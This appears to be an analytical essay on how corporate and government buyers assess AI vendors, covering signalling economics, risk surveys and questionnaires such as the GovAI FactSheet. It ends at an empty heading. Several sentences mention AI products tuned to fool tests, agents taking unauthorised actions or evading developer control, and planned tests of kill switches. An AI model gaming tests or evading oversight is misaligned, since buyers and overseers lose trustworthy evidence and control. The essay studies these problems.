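# What corporate and government buyers ask of AI vendors, and what it does for safety

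## What buyers ask AI vendors for, and why they cannot check the answers

Procurement is how an organisation chooses and contracts for what it buys. Hospitals, city governments and companies procure much of the AI they use, often because they cannot build it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) covers seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to develop their own AI. The vendor is the company that sells the product, and the developer is the company that trained the model inside it. The two may differ, as when a small firm sells hospitals a note-taking assistant that runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

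Buyers want reasons to trust a product before they pay for it. Assurance is anything a vendor offers as such a reason, including a completed questionnaire, a certificate, a test result or a promise to pay if something goes wrong. Johnson and colleagues note that scholars and campaigners hope governments can use their spending power to change what AI vendors build. This can work only if vendors with safe products can give assurance that vendors with unsafe ones cannot.

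### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that drafts clinical notes. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations, splits the purchase into phases. For each step, it names the staff who do the work and the executive accountable for it.

The department that wants the tool begins by writing down its problem and whether solving it requires AI. It also works with the security team to rate the damage a failure could do, from low (email autocomplete) to critical (a ventilator or insulin pump under AI control). Joel Klein, chief digital officer of the hospital group Hackensack Meridian Health, gave Digital Health Insights a shorter set of questions: does the group need the tool, does it already own something that does the job, can it implement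 the tool responsibly, and will the tool last?

Security and compliance staff then vet the vendor, and the chief information security officer is accountable for the vetting. They send a questionnaire and ask for certificates, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor describes how a company's security controls worked over some months. Some questions are much harder to answer than others. CHCANYS, an association of health centres in New York, suggests asking whether the vendor complies with eight "trustworthiness characteristics" from the US standards agency NIST, including safety and fairness. A vendor can simply answer "yes". CHCANYS also suggests asking who is responsible when the AI contributes to a bad outcome, which a vendor will want its lawyer to review.

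Lawyers and procurement staff negotiate the contract, and the general counsel is accountable for it. They try to bar the vendor from training models on the hospital's data, and they negotiate who pays for which mistakes. They also ask for flow-down, which requires the vendor to impose the same security and privacy terms on its own suppliers. Once the hospital has signed, the department that asked for the tool is accountable for checking that it works on real patients' records, and the chief procurement officer is accountable for the vendor's performance. The security and compliance chiefs are supposed to reassess the whole arrangement each year or at renewal, because, as IAPP's *privacy before procurement* warns, the product a hospital approved may have changed six months later.

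One can guess what each person fears from this division of labour. If patient records leak, people will ask the security chief why the vendor passed. If the hospital has to pay for the vendor's error, they will ask the general counsel who agreed to that clause. A tool that never worked will embarrass the procurement chief and the department that wanted it. No one in the council's table of duties is responsible for what the same model does outside the hospital.

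Cities buy in much the same way, but with more paperwork and less leverage. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. In one city, ten evaluators each scored every proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted their terms after harms appeared. One city that could not reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. Many purchases skipped most of these steps. Staff could buy cheap tools on a government card, accept free ones, or "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without anyone negotiating terms.

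Procurement officers also have a reason not to ask for too much, since the city gets no product if no vendor will meet its demands. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, a guide for public buyers, advises them to balance risk against "what the market can realistically provide".

### Four kinds of assurance

It helps to sort what vendors offer by what it would cost a vendor who is lying.

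| Kind of assurance | What the buyer gets | Cost to a vendor with a bad product |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | The vendor's own account of its product, which nobody else has checked | Some staff time |
| Management-system certificate | An auditor's statement that the company has certain policies and processes | Audit fees and the work of setting up the processes; the product can stay as it is |
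| Independent product test | Results from an outsider who has tried the product itself | Repairing the product, or finding a way to fool the tester |
| Binding financial promise | A right to money if a specified thing goes wrong | The payout, multiplied by a high chance of having to make it |

The best-known management-system certificate for AI is based on ISO 42001, an international standard for how a company governs its AI. In Computer Weekly's *Security pros should prepare for tough questions on AI in 2026* (2025), a contributor from the consultancy Advent IM recommends the standard to suppliers because it "signals to clients, regulators and insurers" that they do not treat AI informally. Advent IM sells help with this kind of preparation, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation. The same article says that buyers used to ask "Do you use AI?" in tenders and now ask suppliers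 to describe their controls on data, human oversight and accountability. These questions are better, but buyers still have to rely on what suppliers disclose about themselves.

The order in the table is rough. Lying in a self-disclosure is riskier where the law punishes false statements. A vendor risks less by making a false financial promise if the contract also contains a liability cap, which limits how much one party can be made to pay the other, or if the vendor would go bankrupt before paying. The promise is usually an indemnity, in which the vendor agrees to bear the buyer's legal costs and damages if someone brings a specified kind of claim.

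### Why the seller knows more than the buyer

The economic analysis of this problem goes back to Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose title uses the American slang for bad cars. In the model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars must sell at a single price *p*, and only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which buyers value at 3/2 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*. Buyers will not pay *p* for that, whatever *p* is, so no cars are sold.

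The AI market has not collapsed, but the incentive in the economic model still applies. When buyers judge each product by the average quality, a vendor that spends money on care raises that average slightly and shares the reward with its careless competitors.

A used car's owner eventually learns how good the car is, but a buyer of AI may never learn some things about the product. A hospital may notice after some months that its AI assistant garbles drug names, but it will not notice that its patients' records went into a training set. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that outsiders cannot identify without inside information. The vendor may not know either. If it builds on another company's model, it depends on the developer's answers just as the hospital depends on the vendor's.

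Buyers cannot always use the information they get. A privacy specialist in one of the cities told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but could not tell whether the number it received was good. Vendors computed these figures on their own private datasets, so nobody could use them to compare products.

The standard reply to Akerlof is that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best seller will do so, then the next best, and so on, until buyers can infer that any seller who stays silent is among the worst. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument and points out that the "unraveling" is often incomplete in practice, because sellers can advertise the benchmarks that flatter them and leave out the rest. The city interviews suggest a further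 reason, which is that buyers do not always penalize silence. Vendors regularly refused to give basic information, citing intellectual property, and many of those purchases went ahead anyway. In one city that required a review of every AI purchase, however, the IT director dropped a vendor that called its model's performance figures "proprietary".

Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants chose, over ten rounds, whether to do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when few were bad and too much when many were, and they learned slowly. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of those systems. Even when they saw both accuracy and data quality, participants delegated only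 about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Partial disclosure can therefore help, but the researchers wrote these labels and made sure they were true, whereas a buyer cannot count on a vendor's questionnaire answers being true.

Akerlof lists institutions that arise when buyers cannot judge quality: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by going elsewhere; and licences. AI buyers ask for versions of all of these. Brand names help them least, because customers cannot retaliate for faults they never discover.

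### When a signal is informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a costly signal reveals something about the person sending it. Suppose an employer gains 1 from a weak worker and 2 from a strong one but cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the weak worker 1 and the strong worker half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. The weak worker will not get the required education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the strong worker will if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates them, even if the education teaches nothing. If education cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer still could not tell them apart.

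A signal distinguishes careful AI vendors from careless ones only if it costs a careful vendor less than the sale is worth and a careless vendor more. Suppose a sale is worth $500,000 and filling in a form costs any vendor $10,000. Both kinds of vendor fill it in and come out $490,000 ahead, so the form doesn't help the buyer tell them apart. Now suppose that passing an independent test costs the careful vendor $100,000, because its product needs little work, and the careless vendor $2 million. The careful vendor takes the test and comes out $400,000 ahead, while the careless vendor declines because it would lose $1.5 million.

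The test's effect depends on what the vendor spends the $2 million on. If the money goes to repairing the product, a careless vendor becomes a careful one, and the test does more good than sorting vendors alone would. If the vendor can instead tune its product to the test questions for $200,000, the test doesn't separate careful vendors from careless ones. Reusing results makes cheating more attractive, because a result that ten buyers accept is worth $5 million, enough to make even a very expensive way of fooling the tester profitable.

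A financial promise can also separate careful vendors from careless ones, without a tester. Suppose the vendor must pay $5 million if a defined failure occurs, and the chance of failure is 2% for the careful vendor and 40% for the careless one. The expected costs are $100,000 and $2 million, as with the test. If the payout is capped at $500,000, the expected costs fall to $10,000 and $200,000. Both are well below the value of the sale, so the careless vendor will sign as readily as the careful one.

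Spence adds in a footnote that a signal can be informative about one ability and not about another. This matters for AI because a test that only vendors with good data security can pass may be just as easy for a vendor whose model would help someone make a weapon as for one whose model would not.

### Cosmetic assurance, and what it is not

Assurance is cosmetic when a careless vendor can give it as easily as a careful one, so that it shows nothing about the product. The $10,000 form is an example. Whether assurance is cosmetic depends on the buyer's question, since the same certificate may be good evidence about passwords but no evidence about hallucinations (false statements a model makes up).

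Such assurance can even attract the wrong firms. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied TRUSTe, a company that sold websites a privacy seal. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman tested this with data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software measured how much junk mail websites sent after sign-up and scanned their downloads for spyware. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others in a list of more than 500,000, according to Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a rival with somewhat stricter rules, did a little better than sites without one. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified, so it would have lost money by turning applicants away.

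TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both figures may well be right, but neither compares sites with the seal to sites without it. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, concedes that the two do not match perfectly. The result is still a reason to be wary of seals that are easy to obtain.

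Cosmetic assurance differs from fraud, which requires a false statement, because it can be entirely true. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its product's rate of severe hallucinations was under 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company denied wrongdoing, and the settlement involved no money. The state relied on a consumer-protection statute against "false, misleading, or deceptive acts", according to the law firm Orrick's note *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). If the company had written only that it "takes accuracy seriously", the state would have had no figure to dispute, and hospitals would have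 learned nothing about how accurate the product was.

Weak evidence is still useful if bad products tend to do worse on it. If 70% of good products and 50% of bad ones pass a short pilot, a buyer who starts at even odds should be about 58% confident that a product is good after it passes. Several such pilots can add up to stronger evidence, but forms that anyone can fill in provide none, however many the buyer collects.

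Safety-washing is the broader practice of presenting a company or product as safer than its safety work justifies. It may be aimed at the public, regulators or possible recruits as well as buyers, and it may involve cosmetic assurance, lies or a well-publicised safety team with no power. A careful vendor that honestly fills in a useless form is giving cosmetic assurance but isn't safety-washing. Safety-washing is also harder to prove than cosmetic assurance, because proving it requires some agreement on what safety work is adequate, and people disagree about that in AI.

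### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

When a hospital or city writes questions for vendors, it is mostly concerned with dangers to itself, such as leaked data, wrong output, lawsuits and bad publicity. External harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as a resident whom the police stop because of a faulty face match. Buyers do care about some of this harm. Hospitals owe a duty to their patients, and city staff told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted to protect residents. But in negotiations, external harm tends to come up as a cost to the buyer. One procurement specialist asked, "Will the vendor cover [the city] if we get sued for bias?"

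Catastrophic risk is the risk that misuse of AI, or loss of control over it, causes mass death or damage to society on a comparable scale. Almost all of this harm would fall on people other than the buyer and seller in any one sale. If someone used the model underlying the hospital's note-taking assistant to help start an epidemic, the hospital would bear a very small part of the losses, and refusing to buy the assistant would do very little to prevent the epidemic. A strict test for that danger might well exist, and might cost a careless developer $2 million and a careful one $100,000. But the careful developer recovers its $100,000 only if some buyer makes a sale depend on the result, or if the same work also fixes something that buyers will pay for.

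## Which AI risks buyers say they worry about

Buyers may pay vendors to fix the AI risks that worry them. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations about these worries with the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of data on AI. About 500 organisations answered, none of them in China. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the respondents as people with responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. In a hospital, these would more likely be the security and compliance chiefs than the doctors who want a note-taking assistant.

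Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results for fifteen risks. The third column below shows the percentage-point change in concern since the previous year's survey.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Change in a year | Actively mitigate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | +14 | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | +6 | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 0 | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | −6 | 44% |
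| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | −6 | 40% |
| Unintended system actions | 44% | new item | 29% |
| The organisation's reputation | 37% | −8 | 29% |
| Explainability | 36% | −4 | 23% |
| Fairness | 30% | −4 | 22% |
| Misuse of resources | 27% | new item | 18% |
| Job displacement | 16% | −4 | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | −2 | 6% |
| National security | 12% | +1 | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | +1 | 5% |
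| Political stability | 4% | −3 | 3% |

Reliability is the top concern and the one that grew most. The survey does not list data leakage separately, so a respondent who feared it could have chosen cybersecurity, privacy or compliance, which overlap considerably. Sixty percent of organisations said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, influences their decisions on responsible AI, compared with 43% for the EU AI Act and 36% for ISO 42001.

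Concern about reputation fell from 45% to 37% and now ranks seventh, lower than one might expect. Companies may have become less afraid of an embarrassing chatbot. Or people who used to choose "reputation" because no other option was closer may now choose "unintended system actions", which McKinsey added this time. Reputation is also rarely damaged on its own, so an executive who worries about headlines after a data leak can reasonably choose only "cybersecurity".

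McKinsey questioned different people each time, so the year-on-year changes need careful reading. The earlier survey reached more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. Even random samples of these sizes could differ by 5 or 6 points by chance, and these samples were not random. The rise in concern about inaccuracy is very probably real, and the fall in concern about reputation probably is too. I would not read much into the other changes. The small figures are especially unreliable. In the earlier survey, for example, 9% of organisations were mitigating risks to physical safety, although only 6% considered them relevant.

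### The gap between concern and mitigation

For every risk in the table, more organisations worry about it than act on it. The gap is widest for unintended system actions, at 15 points, probably because companies have very little practice at restraining software that acts by itself, compared with decades of keeping intruders out of their systems. Explainability is next, at 13 points. The gaps for intellectual property (11 points) and privacy (10 points) are about the same as those for cybersecurity and compliance, although McKinsey calls them especially pronounced.

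The reported gap between the share of respondents who consider inaccuracy a risk and the share mitigating it has nearly closed. When McKinsey asked about generative AI in April 2023, 56% of respondents called inaccuracy a risk and 32% were mitigating it, according to FM magazine's *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward*. For cybersecurity, the figures were 53% and 38%. The trade site Cybersecurity Dive says these figures came from 913 people whose organisations had adopted AI. They held all sorts of jobs, though, whereas the 2025–26 respondents were specialists, who are more likely to know about mitigation work and to have an interest in reporting it.

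McKinsey's general survey of 1,719 respondents at all levels in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026, is a fairer comparison. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) separates 92 "high performers", who credit AI with significant value and at least 5% of operating profit, from the other respondents. In each group, at most 56% were working to mitigate any one risk on the list. The specialists' 71% for inaccuracy is therefore probably too high for companies in general, even if mitigation has grown since 2023.

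High performers were much more likely than others to be working on two risks: attackers using AI to exploit technical vulnerabilities, and AI systems taking unauthorised or unintended actions. This may be because they are better managed, but they also use more agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), so more can go wrong. Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, said of an earlier survey that high performers reported more negative consequences from AI than their peers did. If companies worry more about risks they are more exposed to, concern about unintended actions should spread as more of them come to rely on agents.

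Organisations that say they mitigate a risk may not be asking anything of their vendors. A hospital, for example, can deal with inaccuracy by making a doctor check every note, which takes up the doctor's time. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, nearly 60% of businesses planned to have employees validate each of their AI agents' outputs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the hospital cannot check privacy alone, so it has to ask the vendor for a promise or for evidence. The 44% of organisations that mitigate privacy risks may well put more pressure on vendors than the 71% that mitigate inaccuracy.

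Some mitigation may be limited. A survey by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

Only 8% of organisations in the survey by McKinsey and the AI Index reported an AI incident, so few have had much practice responding to one. The definition requires harm such as an injury, a breach of legal obligations or damage to property, so a made-up citation caught in time would not count. Among organisations that had incidents, the share rating their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, but 8% of 500 is only 40 organisations, so 18% is about seven of them.

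### Finance chiefs and government buyers

Different groups rank their concerns differently. Finance chiefs in North America worry most about uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026). Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that companies' top five emerging risks newly included getting their AI strategy wrong and losing out to competitors that use AI. A company that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to buy quickly rather than negotiate at length over assurance.

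The companies in McKinsey's survey mostly chose faults that a vendor's product might have, while US states named weaknesses of their own. NASCIO (2026), the association of the states' chief information officers, lists the challenges states face in adopting generative AI: weak governance, poor data, a shortage of skills, security and privacy, the procurement process, and employees who use AI tools without permission. NASCIO does not present the list as a ranking.

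Part of that difference comes from the questions asked. When McKinsey asked companies about obstacles to responsible AI instead of risks, 59% named gaps in knowledge and training and 48% named limited resources, which is close to what the states say. States also prioritize security. NASCIO's *2026 State CIO Top 10 Priorities* (2025) ranks cybersecurity second, behind AI. I suspect companies and states have broadly similar worries, but states are less able to act on them.

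States are quickly creating AI leadership posts, but many of the new officials lack staff, funding and authority, according to a NASCIO survey reported in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). Deloitte (2026), in a study with NASCIO, found that 94% of states' chief information security officers help write security policy for generative AI. Only 22% of these officers had received a budget increase of 6% or more, down from 40% in 2024. Another 16% reported budget cuts, which none had reported in 2024.

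State security chiefs have one complaint that is absent from the corporate lists. In SecureWorld's *State CIOs, CISOs Issue Distress Signal on AI, Limited Resources*, one objects to "vendors auto-enabling AI features in products already leveraged by our customers" (other state agencies). If a vendor adds a language model to a records system the state bought years ago, there may be no new purchase, and so no questionnaire or negotiation in which to raise a concern.

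The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed technology decision-makers in state and local government and found that 61% feared their agency would become obsolete without more private-sector partnership. EY is a potential partner, so it had a reason to ask. If the fear is real, it weakens these agencies' bargaining position, because a vendor has little reason to accept terms it dislikes from an agency that feels it must buy.

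### What decides a purchase

None of the questions above is about why a buyer chose one vendor over another. In response to KPMG's question, which comes closest, 91% of business leaders called "data security, privacy, and risk concerns" the top influence on their AI strategy for the next six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But that answer combines three things, and "risk concerns" is so broad that a leader worried only about wasting money could have chosen it. An influence on strategy also may not affect the choice of vendor. If all the leading vendors have similar security certificates, a company that cares most about security may still choose on price.

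McKinsey's question about agents is somewhat more useful because it is about why companies hold back. When asked what stood in the way of using agents at full scale, 62% of respondents named security and risk. Technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty followed at 38% each, and only 28% mentioned immature vendors. A company that actually delays its agents over security and risk gives up whatever they would have earned, and vendors ought to notice that loss.

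But the delay cannot have been very long. Tinkoff and colleagues found that, among organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, the share scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. This suggests that a vendor could sell a lot of agents without resolving the concern. The respondents may still have been sincere, since adoption might have been even faster without it.

In the same survey, one respondent in five said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and 32% said that their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. That option gives buyers some leverage over ordinary software firms, but much less over AI model developers, because the coding tools run on their models.

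### Weighing the answers

Neither of McKinsey's lists has an item for catastrophic risk. The nearest ones are national security, physical safety and political stability, which few respondents chose, but someone who fears an AI-assisted epidemic has no obvious item to choose. We therefore can't tell from the surveys whether 1% of buyers worry about catastrophe or 40% do. "Unintended system actions" would cover an agent that evades its developer's control, but most respondents were probably thinking of one that deletes the wrong files. Adding an item on catastrophe could exaggerate the level of worry, because some people will agree that almost any risk is relevant once they see it on a list. Asking buyers to name their worries unprompted would be a better test.

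A second problem is that these respondents answered as managers, about risks to their own organisations. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies how companies treat the public, asked instead about AI's effect on society. In its survey, 47% of corporate leaders expected negative environmental effects, whereas only 14% of McKinsey's respondents considered environmental impact a relevant risk. The two samples differ, but a gap that large suggests that many executives expect harms they do not count as their company's problem. Corporate leaders, investors and the public all ranked "safety and security" as their first concern in Just Capital's survey. That phrase could refer to stolen passwords or to human extinction, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much they worry about catastrophe.

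Asking executives about risks to their own firm is a better way to predict what buyers will demand than asking about AI risk in general, since buyers mostly ask vendors about dangers to themselves. Surveys that ask the narrower question may be a fair guide to those demands even if they badly understate the risks executives see in AI.

McKinsey, KPMG, Deloitte and EY, which run the surveys, all sell advice on managing AI risk. McLain, who leads EY's AI work on technology risk in the Americas, presents the firm's survey in *AI governance has entered its next phase* (2026) under the promise of "closing the confidence gap". McKinsey reports that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI have better practices and earn more from AI, and concludes that such spending is "a key enabler of sustained value creation". But the companies that can spend that much are mostly very large,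 and large companies are further ahead with AI anyway, so company size could explain much of the correlation.

Consultancies that sell help with these risks have a reason to make worry look widespread and mitigation look inadequate, so I would discount the levels they report. I would trust their ranking of the risks more, because they can sell help with accuracy as easily as help with security or compliance. I would be warier of their choice of which risks to ask about, because a consultancy has little to offer a hospital that fears an AI-assisted epidemic, and so little commercial reason to ask about one.

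The most serious flaw is that respondents give up nothing by calling a risk relevant. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from choices that require people to give something up. The careless vendor in the earlier example would have to spend $2 million on repairs before its product could pass an independent test. Suppose it has a hundred customers, each paying $500,000, and all of them tell a survey that cybersecurity is a relevant risk. If ninety would pay 1% more for a product that passes and ten would pay 20% more, the vendor could collect at most $1.45 million for passing, so it will not make the repairs. If the proportions are reversed, it could collect about $9 million and will make them, even though the survey result is 100% in both cases.

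Spending on responsible AI is a better guide to how much organisations worry about AI risks than their stated concerns, though still a rough one. In the survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, 41% of companies with revenues of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. For a company of that size, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue. The figure also doesn't show how much of the money, if any, would go to vendors with safer products.

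Researchers could better estimate what buyers would pay for safety by running a choice experiment. They would show buyers pairs of offers that differ in price, accuracy and independent test results, and use many such choices to estimate how much more a buyer would pay for a product that had passed a given test. The choices would be hypothetical, and people tend to spend imaginary money more freely than real money. But the estimates would be in dollars, so a vendor could compare them with the cost of the changes needed to pass the test. Researchers could also include a test for catastrophic misuse and estimate how much buyers would pay for a product that passed it.

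Records of actual purchases don't depend on hypothetical questions, but they can understate buyers' concern. Several of the US cities in the interviews by Johnson and colleagues bought from vendors that had refused to give basic information. Those cities may not have cared much about the information, or they may have wanted it badly and had no other vendor to buy from.

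## Questionnaires and vendor self-disclosure

Buyers often send vendors a standard questionnaire. This saves buyers from writing their own questions and lets vendors reuse the same answers for many customers.

### Three standard forms

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards for cloud computing, publishes a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ. It accompanies the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of safeguards, or "controls", such as encrypting data or screening staff. The current edition has 320 questions and 247 controls (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, 2026). A vendor can truthfully answer yes even if its audits never check how often the product is wrong. The form also has a section where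 vendors justify their answers and supply evidence, so a careful buyer can see which vendors gave little support for their answers.

Vendors can file their answers in the alliance's public registry, STAR. A self-assessment earns Level 1, and Level 2 requires an outside audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* also offers an automated check that scores a vendor's answers, suggests improvements and adds a badge to the vendor's listing. Because the check scores written answers, better writing may raise the score as much as better security. Microsoft has published its AI-CAIQ answers for Microsoft 365. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), as updated in June 2025, contained OpenAI's answers to the alliance's general cloud security questionnaire.

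The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, covers the risks a company takes on from its suppliers. Its publisher, Shared Assessments, says thousands of organisations use it. According to Rescana, which offers guidance on the form, the full version has several hundred questions in roughly twenty areas, and the 2025 edition added one on AI.

The third form came from local governments. Staff in San José, California, found vendors reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data use, and colleagues elsewhere reported the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies, which vendors should find harder to refuse than one city.

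The coalition's FactSheet is much shorter than the other two forms. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) counts 23 open-ended questions in it. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and in practice vendors must submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete and leave each government to judge whether they are accurate.

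### What the questions cover

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of all 243 controls in an earlier edition of the alliance's matrix. The controls fall roughly into the following groups.

| Subject | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access, encryption, networks, devices and buildings | 78 | Key rotation, automatic lock screen, cabling security |
| Software security, monitoring, threats and incidents | 52 | Penetration testing, output monitoring, guardrails |
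| Data security and privacy | 24 | Data retention and deletion, data poisoning prevention |
| Business continuity, change management and portability | 24 | Backup, quality testing |
| Audit and governance | 21 | Independent assessments, bias and fairness assessment |
| Suppliers | 16 | Supply chain inventory |
| Staff | 15 | Background screening, clean desk policy |
| Security of the model itself | 13 | Model integrity checks, adversarial attack analysis |

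Most items in the largest group would apply just as well to a payroll company as to an AI company. No title in the list mentions dangerous capabilities (such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon), loss of control over a model, or the developer's safety framework. A safety framework sets out which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them.

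Some of the controls would still reduce those risks. Sandboxing and human supervision help contain an agent that misbehaves, and good security makes it harder for thieves to copy a model and strip out its safeguards. But a developer could put all these controls in place without finding out whether its model can help make a weapon. The control titles are only a rough guide to the questions, but the alliance's advice to developers has a similar emphasis. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend an inventory of AI risks and give data breaches, biased models, adversarial attacks and breaches of regulation as examples. They also suggest weighing the "potential for misuse" when deciding which audit findings to fix first, which a developer could take to include weapons or only spam.

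Shared Assessments licenses the SIG's questions rather than publishing them, so the best public evidence of the form's AI content is the standards it draws on. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists ISO 42001 and NIST's AI risk framework. Both give general advice on managing AI risk, and neither specifies a test for dangerous capabilities, so the SIG probably doesn't require one.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 22 items, not counting the vendor and system names. Six describe the product, six cover testing and reliability, and four cover bias. Two cover explanations and accessibility, two cover local law and data protection, and one covers training data. The last is for a link to the vendor's "responsible AI strategy," if it has one. A developer could link to its safety framework there, but none of the 22 items is about catastrophic risk.

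A fair defence of this omission is that national governments take the lead on catastrophic risk while local ones deal with everyday uses of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Neither a city buying software to spot potholes nor most of its vendors can test whether a language model could help start an epidemic.

A city could, however, ask which model a product runs on and then read what the developer has published about that model's safety. The FactSheet item on models calls only for a "general description" and gives "large language model" as an example, so a vendor can complete it without naming the model or its developer. Several people interviewed by Kuehnert and colleagues proposed standard options for commonly used models because "everyone is using GPT". They wanted to save vendors trouble, but the change would also help buyers who care about the developer's safety work.

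The alliance has recognised the gap in its own matrix. In April 2026 it announced an annex that would add controls for catastrophic risk and define the evidence an outside assessor would need. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) gives planned examples, including tests of whether anyone can bypass a human check on an AI system and whether a kill switch works under pressure. Pilot assessments are due in 2027. The project runs on grants, and its founding benefactor is the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to the CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, a page from the alliance's non-profit arm. Standards bodies take grants for many reasons, but the alliance might not have needed philanthropic money for this work if buyers had been pressing for these questions.

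### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

Kuehnert and colleagues studied how the FactSheet works in practice. They interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also collected 39 completed FactSheets, some public and some restricted, that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, that runs from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). They settled disagreements by discussion.

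Vendors did best at explaining their products' purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, seven got full marks, 10 got the middle mark and 22 got the lowest. One vendor wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. The developer of a writing assistant got full marks for disclosing that it trains on a random sample of text from free accounts, after removing identifying details. A buyer who disliked this could respond by paying for a business account.

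No vendor got full marks for performance. Twenty-one vendors reported no results, although the paper also gives 22 as the number that got the lowest mark for evaluation. Eighteen of the 21 named a measure, such as the error rate in transcribing words, but gave no figure for it. None of the vendors that gave figures had used a public dataset. Most vendors also got the lowest mark for governance. Many left the item on responsible AI strategy blank, supplied a broken link or said their processes were still "in progress".

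These marks measure disclosure, so a vendor with an excellent product could get a 1. The researchers also had to decide which FactSheet items matched which part of a scale designed for other documents, and different choices would have changed some marks. The results probably look better than they would for the market as a whole, because these vendors had volunteered for a coalition devoted to disclosure and those that didn't join may well disclose less.

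### Why vendors said so little

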